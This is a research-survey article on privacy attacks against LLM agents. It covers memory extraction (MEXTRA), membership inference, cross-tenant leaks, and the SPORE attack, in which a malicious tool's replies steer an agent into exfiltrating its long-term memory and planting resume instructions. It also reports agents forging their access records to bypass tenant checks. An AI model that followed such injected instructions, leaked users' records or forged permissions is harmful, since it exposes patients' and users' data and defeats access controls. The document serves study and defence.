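# Memory exfiltration, collusion between agents, and the classification of privacy attacks on LLM agents

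## What do LLM agents remember and share, and what counts as a privacy attack on them?

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to text. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading an input, calling a tool such as a calendar or database, and observing the result until it has finished a task for its user. Privacy research on earlier chatbots dealt mostly with what a model had memorised from its training data. Agents raise further problems because they read private files, keep records of past work, and pass data to tools and other agents. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in LLM agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) conclude that filtering the answer, which could protect privacy in a chatbot, is not enough for an agent, because sensitive data moves through database queries, tool calls, stored notes and messages before any answer exists.

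### The agent loop and its memory

For example, a patient might ask a clinic's scheduling agent to move her cardiology follow-up to next week. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides what the agent does next into four steps: memory retrieval, planning, action and memory writing. The agent searches its memory for records similar to the message and finds, say, a note that the patient prefers mornings and another that gives her diagnosis. These records go into the model's input along with the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, the recent conversation and the message itself. The model uses this input to generate an action, here a request to the clinic's calendar for free slots. The surrounding software runs the request, and the agent writes the message and the action to memory.

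The calendar's reply then becomes the new input, and the agent repeats the steps, including the search of the records, so a tool's reply can affect which private records the agent looks up next, just as a user's message can. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit, which Gao and colleagues put at 5 to 20 tool calls per request in common agent frameworks.

Short-term memory holds the recent steps of the current session. It sits in the model's context, the text the model can read at one time, and disappears when a new session begins. Long-term memory is a store that outlasts the session and lets the agent retrieve earlier records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a model with a very large context lacks long-term memory, because nothing in the context carries over to the next session automatically.

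Most long-term stores use a simple retrieval rule. Every record dᵢ in the store D has an embedding e(dᵢ), a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The software computes the embedding of the current input x and places the k nearest records in the context:

R(x) = { dᵢ ∈ D : dist(e(x), e(dᵢ)) is among the k smallest }

The number of records retrieved, k, is usually small. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) examined a health-records agent that retrieves four records at a time and a shopping agent that retrieves three. The health-records agent ranks its records by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, so the closest records may not be similar in meaning. A single retrieval exposes at most k records, so an attacker who wants more has to vary the input. The ranking also doesn't depend on who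 is asking. If all the clinic's patients share one store, the nearest record may belong to somebody else, unless the designer adds a filter on ownership.

In both of those agents, a record consists of a past request and the agent's solution. The request alone can be sensitive, since a clinician's question about how to treat a patient reveals the patient's condition. Other agents store different things. Lin and colleagues list four ways in which content enters long-term memory: the user asks the agent to remember something, the agent summarises a conversation, it records something it observed, such as on a web page, or another agent shares a memory with it. The agent may later compress and merge these entries. The same fact can then be in a raw log, a summary, a search index and a shared store at once, so deleting the entry a user can see may not delete the others.

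### Delegation between agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages or share memory. A clinic, for example, might run a coordinator that talks to patients and a second agent that checks insurance cover. The coordinator delegates by sending the second agent a message in ordinary language. The coordinator's model determines what the message contains, and no fixed form limits it to a name and a policy number.

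*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a case of this kind from an audit of healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The paper presents the case as an illustration and gives no details of the system, but in its large-scale benchmark, messages between agents leaked more often than final answers did.

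Shared memory and messages between agents are internal channels, meaning paths inside the system that the user does not see. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels and class the other five (final outputs, tool inputs, tool outputs, logs and stored files) as external because they cross the system's boundary, although a patient would not normally see the logs or tool inputs either. It can be unclear where that boundary lies. If the insurance agent belongs to the insurer, a message to it leaves the clinic, and Lahjouji and Colaco note that each organisation then sees only its own side of the exchange.

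### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the agent's input. In the indirect form, the text is in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a document, a web page, a tool result or a message. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form early on and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on purpose-built applications. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's model then follows. At the clinic, a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction too.

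The weakness arises because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes. Programmers stopped an older attack, called SQL injection, by having databases keep commands separate from the values that users type in. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

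Prompt injection is a method that can serve purposes unrelated to privacy. The text hidden in the referral letter might make the assistant send out a diagnosis or cancel every appointment on Thursday. Lahjouji and Colaco therefore record the vector (how an attacker triggers a disclosure) separately from the outcome (what the disclosure reveals). This separation is useful because private data also leaks without injection, as in the scheduling agent's message.

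### When a disclosure violates privacy

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation may collect, share or keep only the data that a task requires. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite its legal force in Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the "minimum necessary" standard in US health-privacy law, and they turn the principle into a test that a computer can run. Each scenario has a vault of sensitive fields and a smaller allowed set of fields that the task needs. A leak occurs when a field in the vault but outside the allowed set appears in some channel, either word for word or in a paraphrase close enough to pass a similarity threshold. The median vault holds 29 fields and the median allowed set holds 3. Two domain experts rated how necessary each field was, and a field entered the allowed set only if both judged it at least probably required. Their agreement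 was substantial but not complete, so the test still depends on human judgement about what a task needs.

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, explain that an analyst has to specify five things about a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes (the "transmission principle"). For example, it is acceptable for a patient to give a doctor her own medical data for a check-up. If the recipient is her employer and everything else stays the same, the flow breaks the norms of medicine. Because a new practice can break an old norm and still be legitimate, the analyst then has to consider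 who gains and who loses from the new flow, and whether it serves the values of the context.

The two standards often agree, but a disclosure can meet either one and fail the other. Suppose the scheduling agent tells a nurse about a patient's allergy when it only needed to arrange a time. That is more than the task required, but it may fit the norms among clinical staff. If instead a booking service requires a diagnosis for each appointment and its owner sells the diagnoses to advertisers, the patient has good reason to object even though the agent sent only what the task required.

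Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies that apply contextual integrity to language models and judged that eight of them had replaced it with something else, such as secrecy, data minimisation or legal compliance. The later *AgentLeak* is open to the same criticism, because it cites contextual integrity as its foundation but counts fields outside an allowed set. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes contextual integrity as a distant ideal, partly because social norms are so difficult to define. An allowed set is much easier to write down, which is a practical reason for the substitution. The resulting leak rates are still informative, but they measure departures from data minimisation, so a counted leak is not necessarily a violation in Nissenbaum's sense.

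### Oversharing, risk and breach

Studies of agents often use the word "leakage" for events of quite different severity. When the clinic's coordinator sends the insurance agent a full medical record instead of a policy number, it overshares, meaning it passes on more than the task needs. Nobody outside the clinic has seen the record yet, but it now also sits in a message log and perhaps in the insurance agent's memory. This raises the risk of a breach because a later intruder has more places to find it. A breach happens only when the data reaches someone not entitled to it, for instance when an outsider reads that log.

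El Yagoubi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between internal exposure, "effective leakage" across a trust boundary, and real harm, and say they measure leakage as a proxy for potential harm. Their working definition of leakage is stricter than this scheme suggests, because it also counts a disallowed field in a message between two agents of the same organisation. They defend this by arguing that confidentiality (keeping outsiders out) and data minimisation (limiting what insiders share) are separate duties. That is reasonable for compliance, but it means the leak rate can be high even when there is no breach, and half of their 1,000 scenarios have no attacker.

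A breach can also occur without oversharing, when an attacker takes a record that the agent had good reason to keep. It therefore seems best to reserve "privacy attack" for a deliberate attempt to obtain private information, or to get it to someone else, without being entitled to do so. The mere presence of a record in an agent's memory can be private information. Lin and colleagues describe tests that establish whether a known record is there, and at a clinic for a stigmatised illness that fact alone could do harm.

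### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends heavily on their position relative to the agent.

| Position | What the attacker controls | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Another user | Their own messages to the agent | A patient whose questions bring up other patients' records |
| Author of content the agent reads | A document, web page or email | The sender of a referral letter with hidden instructions |
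| Tool provider | The tool's replies; also receives whatever the agent sends | The company that runs an online booking service |
| Peer agent | Messages to other agents and entries in shared memory | An insurance agent that an outsider has taken over |

Another user can usually question the agent at will. A tool provider has to wait until someone's request calls the tool, and then gets only the few calls that the framework permits. But the provider may receive private data without doing anything. Gao and colleagues give the example of an appointment request that sends health conditions from the agent's memory to an outside healthcare service without the patient's explicit consent. Lahjouji and Colaco call a party that follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should "honest but curious", as opposed to malicious. They also ask whether the attacker sees only final answers or the intermediate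 channels as well, since filtering the answer doesn't protect data from someone who reads the messages.

A compromised peer is a peer agent that an attacker controls or has subverted. It can request data from other agents a little at a time. A compromised peer acting alone is not colluding, because collusion requires two or more agents to coordinate to obtain or pass on information when they are not entitled to do so.

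### Exfiltration and poisoning

Memory exfiltration moves records from an agent's memory to someone not entitled to them. Confidentiality is lost even if the records are unchanged. Memory poisoning plants content in the memory to influence the agent's later behaviour. This is a loss of integrity because the agent now relies on content it should not trust, though no private data may have leaked. For example, planting a false note that a patient has cancelled her treatment is poisoning without exfiltration.

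Attackers can poison a memory from several of the positions above. Lin and colleagues describe AgentPoison, which requires write access to the stored records and succeeded at least 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. MINJA needs only ordinary queries, and eTAMP works through a web page that the agent happens to visit. The attacks' success rates are not comparable, and some leave out a step. InjecMEM, for example, worked in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted record, but in only 35.6% of all cases. These rates all measure control over what the agent does, not data theft.

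Poisoning can still be used for exfiltration. If the planted record instructs the scheduling assistant to attach a patient's history to every booking, the loss of integrity causes a loss of confidentiality each time the assistant retrieves and follows it. In an attack built by Gao and colleagues, a malicious tool leaves content in the agent's memory that restarts the extraction in later interactions, including later sessions. The planting and the theft may be weeks apart, so a monitor that checks one exchange at a time will not check them together.

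## How can one user extract what an agent remembers about others?

When the clinic's patients share one memory store, one patient's message can bring another patient's records into the model's context. The sender cannot read the context, so to extract the records she has to get the agent to copy them into something she can read.

### Extracting documents from retrieval-augmented generation

Researchers first studied this kind of extraction in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is simpler than an agent. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and adds them to the model's context. The model then uses those passages to answer. A company might use RAG to let customers ask questions about its manuals and support emails without wanting anyone to download the emails.

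*The Good and The Bad* (2024) built each extraction query from two parts. The information part determines which passages the search finds, and the command part tells the model to repeat them. In a targeted attack, the attacker writes the information part to find a particular kind of data, such as phone numbers. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to extract as much of the document collection as possible. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) separates the same two problems, retrieval and generation, and adds a component for overcoming the model's refusals. A system's safeguards rarely change, so an attacker can reuse a command that works. Most of the remaining effort goes into reaching passages that earlier queries missed.

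Commercial products were vulnerable early on. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) tested 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. All 25 leaked text from their files, 17 of them after one query and the rest after two, and each query yielded about 750 words on average. But *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) re-tested earlier prompts like these and found that they failed completely or had only limited success, depending on how well the model followed instructions. These results are compatible, since a model that follows its user's instructions well will tend to follow an attacker's too. When the same study poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data, which an ordinary user can't access, it extracted documents word for word from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, 94.1% of the time on average.

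### Why a plain request can fail on an agent

A RAG system answers in text, so a request to repeat passages fits its normal output. An agent may instead output actions or code. A shopping agent that operates a website outputs a search or a click, and a health-records agent may write code and show the user only the result of running it. If the shopping agent's model responds with a list of old records, the surrounding software finds no valid action in the response, and the list may never reach the attacker.

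The request also has to single out the retrieved records from the rest of the agent's context. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* that requests for all previous content often fail because the model attends to the task instructions and ignores the records.

They compared plain requests with requests adapted to the agent's output. On a shopping agent, the plain requests recovered nothing from any of three models, while the adapted ones recovered every record that the search had retrieved. On a health-records agent, the plain requests worked fully with two models and not at all with the third. The plain requests did better on a RAG system with five documents, recovering everything retrieved in at least 92% of trials, compared with at most 20% for the adapted requests. Adapting the request therefore helps an attacker only when the agent's output requires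 it.

Some agents, such as those considered in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026), decide for themselves whether to call a search tool and what to search for. This creates another obstacle for the attacker, whose wording doesn't reach the search directly. The obstacle doesn't arise when the software searches memory automatically with each incoming message, as in the agent loop described earlier.

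### MEXTRA

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, by Bo Wang and colleagues, extends extraction attacks to agent memory with a method called MEXTRA (Memory EXTRaction Attack). The attacker is an ordinary user who wants to recover the queries that other users sent. She has black-box access, which means that she can send queries and see the agent's outputs but cannot inspect the model, the memory or the internal logs.

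Each attacking query has two components:

- The locator identifies the retrieved records as the text to disclose, so that the model doesn't return its instructions or recent steps.
- The aligner asks for the records in a form that the agent's workflow can output. For an agent that writes code, this means making the records part of the result that the code returns. For a web agent, it means placing them in an action whose effect the attacker can see.

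MEXTRA uses a language model to write the many queries the attacker needs, keeping the locator and aligner but varying the wording according to what she knows. At the basic level, she knows only the agent's field and type of task, and asks the model for varied phrasing. At the advanced level, she also knows something about the retrieval rule, in particular whether it compares characters or meanings.

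Knowing the retrieval rule helps an attacker choose how to vary the queries. Under edit distance, two texts of very different lengths are always far apart, since turning one into the other takes at least as many edits as the difference in length. Queries of varied length therefore retrieve records of varied length. If the rule compares embeddings, length matters much less, and varying the subject works better.

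The researchers tested two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 records in memory. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches a database of health records. RAP shops on a simulated website and uses records of earlier purchases as examples. With 30 queries, MEXTRA extracted 50 records (25%) from EHRAgent and 26 (13%) from RAP. Up to 87% of the queries, depending on the agent, returned every record that the search had retrieved from memory.

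RAP retrieves three records per query, so 30 queries retrieve 90 records, counting repeats. MEXTRA obtained only 26 different records, mostly because the queries kept retrieving the same ones.

### Why varied queries recover more

Let n be the number of queries, m the size of the store and, as before, R(x) the set of k records that an input x retrieves. The number of different records that reach the context is

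N = | R(x₁) ∪ R(x₂) ∪ … ∪ R(xₙ) | ≤ min(nk, m)

N equals nk only if no two queries retrieve the same record. Suppose k = 4 and a patient sends the clinic's agent three queries that all resemble questions about heart disease. They might retrieve records {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 6}, which together contain only six different records. If she had written one query close to heart disease, one close to skin complaints and one close to insurance, she might have retrieved twelve different records.

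Each additional query also tends to extract fewer new records. If each of 30 queries drew four records at random from a store of 200, a given record would be missed by one query with probability 0.98 and by all 30 with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.545. The attacker could then expect about 200 × (1 − 0.545) = 91 different records, out of a maximum of 120. Huang and colleagues extracted 55 when they ran 30 queries against a rebuilt version of the health-records agent with the same k and m. Their results overlapped far more than random draws would, probably because the queries all contained similar locators and aligners and so retrieved records from the same part of the store.

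### Which memory settings change the leakage

Wang and colleagues also examined how the memory's design affects the attack. Huang and colleagues later varied several of the same settings, again with 30 queries. The counts below come from their tests.

| Setting | Value | Health-records agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per query | lowest tested | 34 (k = 2) | 25 (k = 1) |
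| | default | 55 (k = 4) | 57 (k = 3) |
| | highest tested | 68 (k = 6) | 83 (k = 5) |
| Records in the store | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| | 200 | 55 | 57 |
| Retrieval rule | edit distance | 55 | 57 |
| | shared words | not reported | 43 |

**Number of records retrieved.** When the agent retrieves more records per query (a larger k), the attacker extracts more with the same number of queries, but the gain is less than proportional. Tripling k from 2 to 6 on the health-records agent only doubled the total, because many of the additional neighbours were records that other queries had already found. Lowering k slows the attacker but also gives the model fewer past examples to work from.

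**Size of the store.** A larger store has more records close to any given query, so different queries are less likely to retrieve the same ones. When the store doubled, the number of leaked records rose from 45 to 55 on the health-records agent and hardly changed on the shopping agent. The share of the store that leaked fell from 45% to 28% on the health-records agent and from 55% to 29% on the shopping agent. For a fixed number of queries, each person's record is thus less likely to leak from a larger store, though more people's records leak overall.

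**Similarity measure.** Wang and colleagues found that memories searched by edit distance leaked more than memories searched by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. Attacking queries all make much the same request, so their embeddings lie close together and retrieve similar records. Edit distance separates them more easily because it responds to length and exact wording. The two studies' totals for the shopping agent fit this explanation. The original agent leaked 26 records with cosine similarity, and the rebuilt one leaked 57 with edit distance, with the same k, store size and number of queries. Other differences between the implementations may have contributed. Cosine similarity isn't a safeguard, though, because an attacker who knows the agent uses it can vary the subject of her queries.

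The **embedding model** matters only if the agent searches by meaning. Changing the model changes the distances between texts, so the same queries may retrieve more or fewer records. There is no general reason to expect a better model to leak less, because a model that is better at finding relevant records also helps the attacker's queries find them.

### Tests on newer models

Huang and colleagues ran their versions of the two agents on MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-plus, DeepSeek and GPT-4o. On every model, the agents disclosed all the records that the search retrieved for each query. The totals were the same across the five models and across five repeated runs.

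These uniform results mean that the retrieval step alone determined the totals, so the experiment is useful for studying memory settings but less informative about how often a model in a working product would comply. The researchers describe their test systems as controlled and don't claim to reproduce the full complexity of deployed agents. The result for Qwen3.5-plus is doubtful, because another test in the same paper found no leakage from the full attack on the health-records agent with Qwen.

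Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave MEXTRA a less favourable test in their paper on *SPORE*, an attack unrelated to the one of the same name by Gao and colleagues. They placed personal data, such as bank account and social security numbers, in a model's context and used MEXTRA's locator and aligner as a baseline. They counted an attempt as successful if it recovered the private item.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within five attempts |
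|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.4% | 11.8% |

These figures cover only half of the original attack, because the data was already in the context and the attack didn't have to retrieve another user's record from a store. A bank account number is also easier for a model to recognise as private than a clinician's old question, and the researchers had little reason to tune MEXTRA, since it was a baseline they wanted to beat. Still, the low rates make it doubtful that the GPT-4o results carry over unchanged to newer models.

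Cui and colleagues recovered the private item from Claude Opus 4.6 in 70% of single attempts, so the zeros for that model do not mean that the data was safe. Their method makes the data look less sensitive and has the model output an altered version of it. The model had learned to refuse an obvious request but could still disclose the information in another form. Both studies date from spring 2026 and do not cover later models. A test that combines a recent frontier model with a realistic shared store would be more informative than either study.

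### Later attacks by users

MEXTRA's attacker writes her queries in advance and doesn't use the agent's replies to improve them. *ADAM*, a 2026 attack, uses the replies to estimate how the private records are distributed and adapts its next queries to that estimate, according to Lin and colleagues. At the clinic, an attacker who had already seen many cardiology records would move on to subjects she hadn't covered. This addresses the overlap that limits MEXTRA, but ADAM still needs the agent to search other users' records.

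Membership inference tests whether a store holds a particular record. In its survey of attacks on RAG, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker sends the system a document with some words missing. If the system fills the gaps correctly, its collection probably contains the document. *MRMMIA* (2026) applies membership inference to chat agents' memories with a series of questions that test what the agent recalls.

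*MRMMIA* reports white-box tests, in which the attacker can see inside the system, on three sets of conversations. Against one of the memory systems tested, the attack detected 98% to 100% of the stored records while wrongly flagging 10% of the absent ones. When it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it detected 37% to 67%. The result at 0.1% matters more in practice, because at 10% an attacker who checked a thousand people against a clinic's memory would wrongly identify about a hundred non-patients as patients. An ordinary patient has no white-box access, so these rates don't show what she could achieve.

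Even normal output can reveal a memory. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) put 15 facts from a user's profile into a model's context, gave it routine writing tasks, and tested whether an adversary could tell from the text which facts had been present. In one example, the adversary did better than chance at inferring the presence of a fact that the text never discussed. This attack reveals that a fact was in the context, but not necessarily its wording. It doesn't require a shared memory store, since the text could be an email that the assistant wrote for its own user, but the attacker can't choose whose memories to draw on.

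### The need for a shared store

MEXTRA works only if the attacker's query can retrieve other people's records. An agent that allows this can also disclose data without an attack. Lin and colleagues cite MemLeak, a 2026 study that traced disclosures between users to pooled retrieval, in which one user's search returned another user's entries.

Sharing a memory still has benefits. An agent can learn from one clinician's query how to answer another's, which is why EHRAgent keeps past queries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent records the methods that work best in a shared file. If one member's experiments concern an unpublished idea, the agent may reveal it when a colleague asks what the group is doing. The colleague is allowed to use the agent and may intend no harm.

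Designers are therefore looking for ways to share only some records. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests this by planting private facts in users' working files and checking whether they end up in another user's memory. Each user's survey answers determine which facts are labeled private, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. The agent has to decide what it may share for each user, so a single list of forbidden topics would not be enough.

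Agents more commonly keep each user's long-term memory separate. Gao and colleagues describe this memory isolation as the main protection in current memory systems. With it in place, MEXTRA's queries would retrieve only the attacker's own past requests.

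## Does giving each user a separate memory stop exfiltration?

Under memory isolation, every long-term record has an owner, and the software checks ownership before it retrieves anything. If Dᵤ is the set of records that belong to user u, an agent working for u searches only that set:

Rᵤ(x) = the k records in Dᵤ that lie closest to the input x

With separate memories, a patient who asks the clinic's agent about heart disease would get the nearest of her own records, even if none of them concerns the heart. MEXTRA and similar attacks depend on choosing the query x well, but no query can retrieve a record from outside the user's own memory, Dᵤ.

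Major products separate memories by user. According to Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers add to their own agents, keeps everyone's records in one database and filters each search by labels for the user, agent, session and application. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter design that also gives each user a separate context and separate tool responses.

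*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested isolation between departments of an organisation, each with its own model instance and confidential documents. None of the attack prompts extracted another department's data. The tests used only prompts, so the result doesn't cover attacks through stolen database credentials or logs shared between departments.

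### Gaps in the isolation itself

The guarantee holds only if the software draws the boundary of Dᵤ correctly and the model cannot affect whose records it searches. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the model can affect this, in a service with many tenants, meaning customers or sites whose data must not mix. A tool for such a service often takes the tenant's name as input and checks that the user is allowed to access that tenant. When an agent calls the tool, the model fills in the name, so injected text can change it. A manager responsible for several hotels is allowed to access all of them, so the check passes even when the agent requests the wrong hotel's data.

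In their tests, models requested data from outside the intended tenant in 26 of the 41 trials that gave them a plausible pretext, and the server granted all 26 requests. After the researchers removed the tool's tenant argument, the agent could no longer make such requests through the tool. But in 12 of 56 trials it bypassed the tool by forging the record of which tenants it could access, which was writable in the test setup.

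A memory service can also enforce boundaries at the wrong level, separating fleets of agents but not the agents within a fleet. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service in which each agent of one organisation had its own scope. Semantic search returned records from another agent's scope in 43.9% of the 164 probes that should have found nothing. None of 80 probes crossed between separate fleets.

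Giving each user a separate memory store doesn't prevent leaks through a cache that users share on the model's server. A server that runs one model for many users may save computation by sharing intermediate results between prompts that begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of the security of agents' tools, warns that this shared cache can leak one user's prompt to another.

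Engineers can fix all these faults, for example by identifying the tenant from the user's login or giving each user a separate cache. The attacks in the rest of this section can work even when the isolation has no faults.

### Tool arguments as a way out

The filter in Rᵤ(x) fixes u, but it doesn't restrict who wrote x. Suppose the clinic's agent is working for a patient and calls an outside booking service. The service's reply becomes the next x, so it affects which of the patient's records enter the context. The model then writes the arguments of its next call to the service, such as a date and a reason for the visit. Any details from those records that it includes go to the booking service, even though no other user can search the patient's memory.

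A ban on private data in arguments would stop this, but it would also stop many tools from working. A booking service, for example, needs a name and a date. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found privacy-related information in 6,657 of them.

*MalTool* (2026) distinguishes data that a tool receives as arguments from files that it reads itself. A malicious tool on the user's computer may be able to open the agent's memory files directly, as other malware can, though file permissions or encryption can block this access. A remote service cannot open those files, so it needs the model to send the data.

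In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models leak their context to a malicious tool. Users install tools from public directories, and the agent chooses among them by reading their names and descriptions. The researchers trained a language model to write a name and description that would lead an agent to choose the malicious tool and pass it the contents of the context. The description presents this information as something the tool needs to work reliably, without openly instructing the agent to leak anything.

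Across 200 simulated users, the agent chose the tool in 92% of cases when the attack targeted the user's prompt, and the prompt arrived almost word for word. When the attack targeted the conversation history, the agent chose the tool in 89% of cases, and the copies were somewhat less exact. The attack also worked on the list of installed tools, but less well. Jia and colleagues didn't test long-term memory, but the agent places retrieved records in the same context as the conversation, so there is little reason to think those records are safer.

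An agent can leak data without disrupting the user's task. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), the agent still answers the user's question, but after its normal tool calls it makes one more, to a supposed logging tool, with the user's query, the last tool's response and the agent's answer as arguments.

The attacker also doesn't have to own a tool. *ZoneClaw* (2026) gives an example on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The attacker sends an email claiming that company rules require a copy of all outgoing mail to go to an audit address, and OpenClaw stores the rule in its memory. When the user asks it in a later session to send a colleague a status update, OpenClaw adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. The tool is the user's ordinary email program, and the harmful argument is the list of recipients.

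### SPORE and its two obstacles

These attacks take what is already in the context or what the agent happens to send. SPORE (Gao et al., July 2026) is designed to extract an agent's entire long-term memory, even though the agent retrieves only a few records at a time.

The attacker develops a tool that the victim's agent uses. They distribute it through a public marketplace and can change its server's replies afterwards, so a check at installation may find nothing wrong. They can't see the model's parameters, its prompts or the victim's memory, and they don't know what the victim's records are about. But they can open an ordinary account with the same agent, fill that account's memory with their own data and practise the attack there.

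An attack from the previous section works poorly when placed in the tool's reply. The reply would contain a retrieval cue, such as "diabetes", followed by an instruction to disclose what the search finds, but the software computes one embedding for the whole reply. The instruction is the same every time and shifts the embedding away from the cue, so cues about health and finance retrieve many of the same records. The researchers tried to find an instruction that would not shift the embedding, but candidates that disturbed the search less also took control of the agent less often.

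The other obstacle is that the attacker has few opportunities. The agent calls a weather tool only when the user asks about the weather, and if the attack then reaches the framework's limit of 5 to 20 tool calls, the user gets an error message instead of a forecast.

### Separating the instruction from the cue

SPORE gets around both obstacles by spreading the attack over several replies:

1. The tool's first reply contains only the instruction, which tells the agent to keep calling the tool and to pass along what it retrieves. The agent keeps this reply in its short-term memory.
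2. Each of the next replies contains only a cue. The search therefore uses an undistorted query, while the model can still read the instruction from the first reply. It calls the tool again with the retrieved records as arguments.
3. Shortly before the limit on tool calls, the tool sends a last reply that leads the agent to answer the user's question normally and leaves behind an instruction to resume later.

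In a cycle of five replies, three are cues. If the agent retrieves three records for each cue, those cues can bring up at most nine, so the attacker needs many cycles and has to choose the cues carefully.

The choice of cues is a coverage problem. Let aₜ be the cue in round t and dₖ the k-th closest record to it. The search returns the records inside a ball around the cue's embedding, with radius

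rₖ = ‖e(aₜ) − e(dₖ)‖

The first cue has already retrieved every record closer than rₖ, so a second cue near the centre of the same ball will find few new records. As in the previous section, the aim is to make the union of all retrieved sets, R(a₁) ∪ … ∪ R(a_N), as large as possible, but SPORE uses the stolen records to decide where to search next.

It does this in two ways. To explore the neighbourhood of records it has found, it reuses one of them as a cue, preferably one at the edge of its cluster and far from the other clusters. To reach a new region, it takes keywords from the stolen records and scores each keyword a by its distance from the nearest cluster centre c:

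S(a) = min over c of (1 − cos(e(a), c))

The keyword farthest from everything explored so far gets the highest score. At the clinic, a cardiology note might mention an insurance claim, and the word "insurance" could lead the attacker from heart patients to billing records. When four cues in a row find nothing new, SPORE switches to the other method.

The attacker computes these distances with their own embedding model, which doesn't have to match the victim's. With three different models, the extraction rate stayed between 78% and 80%.

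### Resuming after the tool call ends

The instruction to resume can stay in short-term memory. For example, a user might check the weather for a trip and then ask about restaurants in the same conversation. Because the instruction is still in its context, the agent calls the weather tool again, though the new question doesn't require it. Each successful call refreshes the instruction. The instruction disappears when enough ordinary exchanges push it out of the context or when the user opens a new session.

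Alternatively, the tool can have the agent write the instruction to long-term memory, inside an ordinary note on a common topic, such as the user's plans for the week. When the user later asks about that topic, the agent retrieves the note and the extraction starts again. Isolation doesn't prevent this memory poisoning, because the agent writes the note to its own user's store.

### Results in three scenarios

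Gao and colleagues filled a victim's memory with 200 records of patient-doctor conversations and tested three patterns of use. The figures are the share of those records that the attacker obtained.

| Use of the malicious tool | Where the instruction persists | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 200 requests call it | Not needed between requests | 80.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
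| Occasional: 20 requests call it, each followed by other questions in the same session | Short-term memory | 47.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| Once, followed by 200 routine questions in new sessions | Long-term memory | 76.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

The paper describes the 80.0% as the result with unlimited triggers, which in practice means 200 triggers for 200 records. A trigger is a user request that calls the malicious tool. With one trigger and persistence in short-term memory, SPORE obtained 14.0% from the agent running on GPT-5-mini, and 25.0% with five triggers.

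One trigger in the last row achieves more than the twenty triggers in the row above because a note in long-term memory doesn't expire, and the researchers wrote the 200 routine questions to resemble the note's topic, so the agent kept retrieving it. When the questions had little to do with the note, the rate fell from 76.5% to 42.0%. A real user's questions would probably vary more than those 200 did.

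The researchers compared SPORE with three attacks designed for users to carry out, which they adapted by putting the cue and the instruction together in the tool's reply. In the frequent-use scenario with GPT-5-mini, MEXTRA extracted 3.0% of the records. IKEA, which develops new cues from concepts in earlier results, extracted 12.5%, and RAG-Thief, which writes continuations of stolen passages and uses them as cues, extracted 30.0%. When the researchers separated the instruction from the cue in these attacks as well, SPORE still extracted nearly twice as many records, so its way of choosing cues matters too.

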